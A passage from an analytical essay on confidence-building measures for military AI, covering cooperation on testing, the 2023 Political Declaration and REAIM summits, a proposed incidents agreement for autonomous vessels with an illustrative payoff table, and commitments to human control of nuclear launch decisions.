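In the first case, helping has a small advantage, which would disappear if help made war about 8 percent more costly instead of 5. In the last case, the cost of war could rise by almost 20 percent before helping became a mistake. The middle case is the most troubling for supporters of these measures, because a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of a deliberate attack cancels the whole reduction in accidents.

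The calculation assumes that better testing makes accidents rarer, which may be wrong if better testing also leads the rival to field more machines. A hundred drones, each with a 2 percent annual chance of a dangerous failure, will have two such failures a year on average. If better testing halves the failure rate and the rival then expands its fleet to 300, it can expect three. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers to a "seatbelt-and-brakes" problem, since safety equipment also lets people drive faster. Whether this happens depends on how far unreliability deters a particular military from deploying a weapon, a question that Imbrie and Kania left for later research. If the rival would field the weapon anyway, the case for helping it test looks much stronger.

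The kind of help also matters, because some safety technologies make weapons more effective. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which the United States offered to share with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, improve safety without making a warhead more destructive. Imbrie and Kania suggested failsafe mechanisms and software that supervises other software as possible equivalents for AI. Some of these would be good candidates for sharing, such as a device that makes a drone return home when it loses contact, but a method that makes target recognition more reliable directly improves the weapon.

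Later studies have tried to find the safer subjects. RAND considers non-technical topics, such as how to run a safety institute or where to set "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, less risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies research on verification and on shared protocols as particularly suitable. On the 2021 panel, Toner mentioned methods that let a computer check a property of a system without showing the system to the inspectors. She compared them to a sniffer dog checking an unopened suitcase.

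Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed that, instead of striking a bargain, each government reduce AI risks because it considers this good for its own security, whatever the other does. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the idea and suggests that the two sides exchange testing protocols without making their own testing depend on the other's, so that neither stops testing because the other cheated. The protocols could still improve the other side's weapons, so governments have to choose what they exchange.

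### Where the lists differed

Imbrie and Kania published their brief in 2019. Horowitz and Scharre's report appeared on 12 January 2021. The same day, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021). In March, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, devoted a chapter of its final report to the risks of military AI. The table leaves out Horowitz and Kahn's article, which was an appeal to a new president.

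| Measure | Imbrie and Kania | Horowitz and Scharre | National Security Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The place to start | Not a separate measure | Not among its recommendations |
| Official talks | Add AI to existing talks with China and Russia | Direct talks between militaries | Add AI to talks with Russia and create similar ones with China |
| Testing standards | Discuss them with rivals in time | International, useful mainly to like-minded states | Develop them with allies |
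| Safety research | Joint projects, and perhaps shared safety devices | Joint civilian research | No joint research with rivals |
| Checking compliance | Revive the idea of Open Skies, a treaty on observation flights | Useful agreements need not wait for it | Fund research on technical methods |

Imbrie and Kania were the most willing to work with rivals on the technology itself, though only after smaller steps had succeeded. Horowitz and Scharre gave more attention to encounters between armed machines and proposed rules for them. Horowitz and Kahn told the incoming administration that it could reduce the risk of inadvertent war while still pursuing American military leadership. Later that year they distinguished three dangers: accidents in which a system malfunctions, escalation caused by leaders who use a system badly, and conflicts that begin because uncertainty about algorithms distorts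 the signals between states. Better testing mainly addresses malfunctions, while talks mainly address the uncertainty between states.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* expressed the most confidence in the United States. NSCAI judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure safe and lawful weapons, and found little evidence that American competitors had equivalent procedures. It therefore wanted the United States to set standards with its allies and to use talks with China and Russia to stress the need for rigorous testing. This approach largely avoids the testing dilemma. But allies are the countries least likely to end up in an accidental war with the United States, so standards shared only with them leave most of the danger in place.

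According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the Commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". Yet it wanted both countries to pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that nobody could verify this. The two positions are compatible if the nuclear pledge only commits governments to what they already want to do.

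The Commission's reasoning about the nuclear problem fits an assurance game, although it called the problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma". It assumed that a state confident of its rivals' restraint would have less reason to build the risky system. Confidence-building measures can help in an assurance game because the obstacle is fear, whereas trust would not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, openness may stop armies that cut corners on testing only because they expect others to, but it will not stop those that would do so anyway to get ahead.

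Scharre disclosed on the panel that he and Horowitz had both consulted for the Commission, so the overlap between the two lists is not independent agreement. Toner noticed a tension in the report between the chapter on getting the Pentagon ready for AI, which left readers thinking that the United States was moving as fast as it could, and another chapter that explained how hard such systems were to test.

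### The Political Declaration of 2023

Horowitz soon had a chance to act on his own list when he joined the Pentagon in 2022 to direct a new office for policy on emerging capabilities. He later became a deputy assistant secretary of defense. He was at the Pentagon when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023 and when the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy the following month. His career shows how a researcher's ideas can reach government, but not how much of the policy came from him.

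The declaration is a loose code of conduct of the kind he and Scharre had described. Its final version has ten measures and no legal force. According to Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, endorsers accept that military AI needs a responsible human chain of command, and that states should minimise unintended bias and accidents and take appropriate measures throughout a system's life. Grantland and colleagues quote a provision that methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The provision may make weapons safer, but it gives rivals no information because the auditors are a state's own staff.

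The number of endorsers grew quickly. In November 2023, Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported that they included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Russia did not join either. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in the United States with 161 participants from 60 countries, at which the endorsers planned three working groups.

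That is a respectable result for a voluntary document, but the risks on the 2021 lists came mainly from confrontations between the United States and China or Russia, and Washington cannot learn anything about either country from a code among American partners. The code can still reduce accidents in the partners' own forces. A 2023 workshop extended the search for confidence-building measures to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which are made mostly by companies.

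### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also includes companies and researchers. Governments endorsed a short document at each of the three summits.

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
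| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. As the documents became more specific, first China and then the United States stopped supporting them, though changes in American politics had more to do with the American decision than the wording did.

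Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña signed the joint declaration on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The declaration contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and robust testing. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", and each government decides for itself how to apply that exception. REAIM (2026) opens by recognising that military AI can protect civilians and support better decisions.

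Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Grantland and colleagues link the American refusal to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 countries. It includes Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan, but not Russia, India, Israel, Poland or the three Baltic states.

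RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit and thinks any future one would have to do more than produce another document. Discussion has partly moved to the United Nations, and Vestner and Cleobury's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that states have added a new forum on military AI there. Meanwhile, UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines to suppliers, which makes sense because they build and often test the systems that governments promise to use responsibly.

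### Whether anyone has behaved differently

Nobody has publicly shown that a government delayed a weapon, tested it more thoroughly or told a rival something new because it had endorsed the Political Declaration or a REAIM document. This is only weak evidence that the documents had no effect, since most testing is secret and there would rarely be a public record of an official quoting a principle to win an argument. American compliance would be little evidence of the declaration's effect, because the United States, which sponsored it, already had much of the policy in place. Romansky wrote in 2025 that a "chasm" remained between the principles states had accepted and their use in building and operating AI.

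The United States is the closest thing to a test, since its government changed after it made the commitments. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Fudan University (2026), it replaced the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military To Accelerate Use of AI While Protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the new memorandum still acknowledged the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. Supporters of national principles can point out that the language of oversight survived the change to a hostile government. A sceptic would answer that the same language accompanied both a cautious policy and a fast one, so it probably restrained neither.

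Talks with China remain possible but narrow. American and Chinese officials planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to define urgent safety concerns and consider sharing research. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert attempt to contain it, and is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control has usually required. That reluctance hinders exchanges about testing more than it hinders rules on how a drone behaves near a foreign ship, because the ship's crew can observe the drone's behavior.

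## Rules for encounters between autonomous systems and limits in nuclear forces

The most detailed proposal in Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report for CNAS is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces. It relies on the fact that a ship's crew can see how close a drone comes, even if the drone's owner will not disclose how it works. The report also proposes two limits on nuclear forces. Unlike most of the other measures on the report's list, these three would restrict what armed forces do with their machines.

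### An incidents agreement for machines

States were already clashing over uncrewed vehicles. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019. People made those decisions, but if machines made them on both sides, even simple programs could interact in ways neither owner expected. In 2011, for example, two booksellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other until a book about flies was priced at more than $23 million on Amazon.

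Horowitz and Scharre used the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as one model for these rules. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they planned to send into disputed areas, and officers would meet to discuss problems. States could use a hotline to deal with incidents as they happened.

Their other model was maritime prize law, which governed how ships treated one another in wartime. It began in the 12th century, and European states developed it further between the 15th and 19th. Captains at sea could not ask their governments for instructions, and many were privateers, who sailed private ships with a licence to attack enemy trade. Prize law told them which ships they could attack, how ships should identify themselves, how much force to use and what to do with the cargo and crew. An autonomous vessel also acts without orders for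 a time. Unlike a captain, though, it could not interpret the rules or answer for breaking them, so a navy would have to turn the rules into software and answer for the results itself.

Horowitz and Scharre thought that the agreement need not be legally binding, but that states should write it down so that everyone knew what to expect. Ideally, a state that broke a rule would harm itself. The law of war already has rules of this kind. If soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire, the enemy will stop accepting surrenders. If an army refuses to take prisoners, the enemy has a strong reason to fight to the death.

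An incidents agreement would be easier for other navies to check if it dealt mainly with distance, speed and signals. A rule to stay 500 metres away applies at every meeting, so fifty orderly encounters are evidence that a navy follows it. They are weaker evidence that it follows a rule about when to open fire, because a vessel programmed to attack under certain conditions may behave perfectly until those conditions arise.

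Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement. In 2026 Horowitz still recommended that states negotiate an incidents agreement. He thought it could build on existing talks between the United States and China on maritime incidents and would work best in peacetime.

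### Two vessels in disputed water

A state can announce, without waiting for an agreement, that its autonomous ships will return fire if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to declaring which side of the road one will drive on. If every state adopted a "shoot-second posture", in which its machines never fired first, the result could be stable.

In an invented example, two states each send an armed autonomous vessel into water that both claim, and each programs its vessel either to fire on contact or to fire only in return. A state gains 2 points if it sinks the rival's vessel and loses 2 if its own is sunk. Any shooting also starts a crisis in which each state loses *c* points. The first shot always disables its target, and if both vessels fire on contact, each has an even chance of shooting first.

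A state that fires on a vessel holding its fire gets 2 − *c*. If both hold fire, each gets 0. If both fire on contact, the gain and loss from the sinking cancel out on average, and each state gets −*c*. The table gives one state's result for three values of *c*.

| What happens | *c* = 10 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vessels hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its vessel fires on one that holds fire | −8 | −1 | +1 |
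| Its vessel holds fire and the rival's shoots | −12 | −5 | −3 |
| Both fire on contact | −10 | −3 | −1 |

When *c* is 10 or 3, the harm from a crisis outweighs the benefit of a sinking, so a state that expects restraint does best to hold fire. "Shoot second" is then self-enforcing and needs no inspectors or penalties. But at any value of *c*, a state that expects an attack does better to fire on contact. With *c* at 10, a state does better to hold fire if it thinks the chance that the rival's vessel will shoot on contact is below 80 percent. With *c* at 3, the limit falls to 33 percent. Notification and a record of orderly encounters could help keep a state's estimate below this lower limit, because they give each side grounds for expecting restraint.

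When *c* is 1, each state does better by firing on contact, whatever its rival does. Both therefore fire and get −1, although both would prefer 0, and no declaration would change this. Prize law broke down for submarines in a similar way once Germany decided in 1917 that sinking ships without warning was worth the risk of war with the United States. In a war that has already begun, a further incident may add little to a state's losses, which helps explain why Horowitz expects an agreement to work best in peacetime.

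Bogosian expected governments to settle incidents more easily if only machines were lost. Taking the crew off a vessel would therefore lower *c*, making an incident less dangerous but a first shot more tempting. Building sturdier vessels would reduce that temptation. If the first shot disabled its target only 70 percent of the time, and return fire otherwise sank the attacker, the expected gain from shooting first would fall from 2 to 0.8 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2), which is less than the lowest value of *c* in the table.

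The example also assumes that a vessel correctly detects when it has been fired on. Suppose each vessel misclassifies something harmless as an attack once in every 1,000 encounters. If such vessels meet in pairs 500 times a year, there are 1,000 opportunities for a mistake, and the annual chance of at least one mistaken shot is 63 percent. The other vessel would then return fire, and each government could sincerely say that its vessel had fired only in self-defense.

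Horowitz and Scharre noted that commanders of crewed ships may also fire in self-defence, but a commander can consider whether a bang was really a shot. An autonomous vessel has no crew to protect, so a navy could program it to withdraw without firing. This would prevent mistaken shots but also let a rival seize the vessel at little risk, as China did with the American underwater drone.

### Marking machines and closing areas to them

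A commander who meets an unfamiliar vessel would like to know whether a person is controlling it. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states use paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous their systems are. Armed forces already use similar signals. A fighter pilot, for example, may tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath.

However, the missiles are physically present, while a light that means "autonomous" does not prove anything about the software. Horowitz and Scharre recognised that marking would work only if states had strong reasons to tell the truth. A navy might mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous so that it could blame an attack on a malfunction. It might also hide a boat's autonomy so that an enemy wasted effort jamming a radio link the boat did not need. Navies have used deceptive markings for centuries, since custom let a warship sail under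 a false flag if it raised its own before firing.

Even an honest marking could mislead, because many systems have several modes and "levels of autonomy" have no settled meaning. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that even trained operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, citing the Air France airliner that crashed in 2009. A foreign crew looking at a coloured light would know far less. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. They also suggested that particular types of vehicle could become known for particular behaviour, much as some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others cannot. This would be harder to fake than a light, but a software update could still change a vehicle's behaviour.

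States could also keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliners' flight paths and waters that several countries claim. Horowitz and Scharre also mentioned exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. But states usually disagree about who owns the most dangerous areas, and a government that agreed to keep its systems out might seem to weaken its claim or give up its right to sail there. Horowitz and Scharre thought the idea would work best where states already accept that an area is in dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

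Closing economic zones would be particularly one-sided. American forces operate off China's coast much more than Chinese forces operate off America's, so the rule would give China part of what it seeks through dangerous intercepts. Keeping armed machines out of airliners' flight paths is a more promising place to start, because it does not affect anyone's territorial claim.

A closed area would also be easier to monitor if it excluded every uncrewed vehicle, because observers can usually tell whether a small boat has people on board, but not whether someone is steering it remotely. The drawback is that states would have to give up remotely piloted machines too, as they would under Scharre and Lamberth's proposed ban on small armed drones.

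### Human control of every launch decision

For nuclear forces, Horowitz and Scharre first proposed that the nuclear powers agree to keep people in control of every launch decision. This would rule out any system that fires nuclear weapons automatically, including a "dead hand", which retaliates after an attack has killed a country's leaders.

The most obvious benefit of limiting autonomy in nuclear forces is that a faulty machine could not start a nuclear war by itself. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, did not believe it and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Oko did not use machine learning, but an automatic launch system connected to it might have fired.

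Negotiating such an agreement would also give states a chance to ask newer nuclear powers how they make launch decisions. A government that wants human control for its own reasons can commit to it without knowing whether its rivals will do the same. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly favoured using AI throughout the Department of Defense but made an exception for nuclear command and control, which he called "the ultimate human decision" when asked about an American dead hand.

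The rule covers only the last step. Horowitz would let states use AI to recognise missile launches as long as a person decides how to respond. Engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. An enemy might also try to deceive it. If a future watch officer trusted the software more than Petrov trusted Oko, a false alarm could reach a president, who would then make the decision personally but base it on the software's mistake. The same software might also recognise a launch sooner and give the president more time to think, and a rule about the final decision does not determine which of these effects is larger.

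### No uncrewed launch platforms

Horowitz and Scharre also proposed that states promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers or other vehicles designed to return from a mission. The promise would apply to vehicles that launch missiles and torpedoes but not to the missiles and torpedoes themselves, which have always been uncrewed.

A crew on board provides a further safeguard because it can resist hackers who take over a bomber's communications and physically intervene if the software fails. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had uncrewed nuclear platforms in service, so a promise not to deploy them would not require any state to scrap weapons. A state could also withdraw its promise later if it decided that the platforms were necessary and safe. Some American officers already favored keeping a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air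 Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop."

Russia had shown more interest. Its officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon. The vehicle, now called Poseidon, shows how hard it would be to distinguish banned platforms from permitted weapons. Horowitz considers it more like a torpedo than a platform, and the proposal allows torpedoes. But in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, as people normally expect of a submarine. Its details are unclear, and experts disagree about whether a working version exists.

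Uncrewed vehicles also have advantages for a state with few nuclear weapons. An uncrewed aircraft that refuels in flight could stay up for weeks because it has no crew to tire, and an uncrewed submarine could remain hidden for years. Both would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack than vehicles that have to keep returning to base. If that made a government less afraid of losing its weapons, it would have less reason to use them early in a crisis. But on longer missions, the government would also depend for longer on software and a radio link that nobody on board can check.

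### The case for a dead hand

The strongest objection to both proposals is that automation may make some governments feel safer and act more patiently. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a nuclear attack has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, even if it may be false. If an automated "dead hand" guarantees retaliation, the leader can wait. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that banning dead hands might make some states more likely to strike first or to respond to a false alarm.

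The Soviet Union appears to have built its Perimeter system for this purpose. According to most accounts, which Horowitz summarises, Perimeter worked in stages:

1. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it contacted the General Staff.
2. If nobody answered, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
3. It then fired rockets that carried radio transmitters and broadcast the order to attack the United States.

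Researchers disagree about how the Soviet "dead hand" system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the version that Horowitz and Scharre describe, the system automatically transferred launch authority to a fairly junior officer, who made the final decision without the senior commanders' normally required approval. If so, even this best-known example of a dead hand might comply with a rule that only a person may launch nuclear weapons. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify which person decides and what that person must know. The American system for sending launch orders is also partly automatic, but a person has to start it.

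Whether a dead hand lowers the risk of war depends on how reliable it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frightened government has a 2 percent chance of launching because of a false alarm over ten years. A dead hand lets its leaders wait, which cuts that chance to 0.5 percent, but it adds a 1 percent chance that the system itself launches by mistake. The total risk falls to about 1.5 percent. If the system's chance of error is 2 percent instead, the total rises to about 2.5 percent. A government could hardly measure the real figures, because it cannot test the system in the conditions it is built for, such as the destruction of the capital.

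The risks and benefits of a dead hand also fall on different people: it reassures the state that builds it, but a mistaken launch would first kill people elsewhere. A government might reasonably accept the system for itself but want no other government to have one.

Well-hidden submarines and communications that survive an attack can give leaders the same reassurance with less danger. Horowitz therefore expects a state's willingness to automate to depend largely on its confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. He adds that authoritarian leaders might want fewer people between themselves and a launch, because officers can disobey. His argument implies that such states, which most need to promise human control, are the least likely to do so.

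### What the nuclear powers have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted a version of the first proposal in July 2022, about eighteen months after Horowitz and Scharre published it. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), issued before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, commits them to keeping people involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch decision to at least some warning and analysis. But the sentence begins with "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments did not present it as a change. The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

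On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission had recommended this kind of pledge in 2021. The pledge is narrower than the 2022 Western statement because it does not mention the information on which leaders base the decision. But it came from two rivals, and China had not joined the 2022 statement.

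The following year, other states tried to turn these statements into a general standard. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the systems that states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell other states about them voluntarily where national security allows.

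| Text | What people should control | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | United States, Britain, France |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons |

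The resolution cites the American, Chinese, British and French promises with approval, yet none of the four countries voted for it. The United Nations record shows 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS reports several states' objections to the resolution. The United States, Britain and France objected that it did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out other risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage their forces and how much they disclose.

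The American vote was also part of a wider change of policy. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, having supported a similar one the year before. It said the companion text risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology. Britain and France did not oppose the companion resolution, so their votes on the nuclear text need a different explanation. The one they gave is plausible, because a government that wants AI to help it analyse warnings has reason to be wary of a demand for control over the whole system.

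American nuclear forces use AI for analysis. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helped interpret large amounts of data. This does not break the 2022 promise, which requires human involvement but does not prohibit software. Outsiders cannot tell how much human involvement remains.

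States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure it, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) had already judged that rivalry and uneven commitments limited what the 2025 resolution could do.

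### Whether the promises cost anything

Horowitz and Scharre expected cheating on a promise of human control to do little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise already matched how they made launch decisions. The commitments so far fit this expectation well. The Western governments described theirs as existing policy, and none of the four governments is publicly known to have dismantled or redesigned a system as a result. The resolution cites no promise from Russia, the state with the clearest interest in automatic retaliation and uncrewed nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine and its wider dispute with the West may also explain this, so its absence is only weak evidence that it stayed out to avoid restricting such systems.

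Governments did not always accept limits that would have required little of them. Britain and France voted against a resolution that resembled their own policy. None of the three texts in the table mentions uncrewed launch platforms, although the United States had already decided to put a crew on the B-21 and a ban would have required few states to give up anything they had. Governments evidently also wanted to keep their future options open and choose their own wording. RSIS suggests they thought even a non-binding resolution could create expectations that others might later hold them to.

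A promise not to build a dead hand can be useful even if the state gives up nothing today by making it. If a state is considering a dead hand mainly because it thinks a rival is building one, a credible denial from the rival removes that reason, just as an expectation of restraint keeps the two vessels from firing. A public promise also gives officials an argument against a later government that wants to automate. But a government with a secret dead hand could make the same promise. Rivals would learn more if a state let them observe an exercise of its launch procedures, but that could reveal how to disrupt those procedures.

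A promise to rule out automatic nuclear retaliation may also become harder to keep. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in early 2026. Most supporters of arms control want lower limits, but Horowitz observes that larger arsenals could reduce the temptation to use AI dangerously, because more weapons would survive an attack. AI could increase that temptation by helping armed forces find mobile missiles and submarines. He doubts that this will be easy, since a missile launcher can move before a strike arrives and tracking submarines would take a vast number of sensors. But a government that merely feared such tracking might still want the automatic retaliation it had once been willing to rule out.
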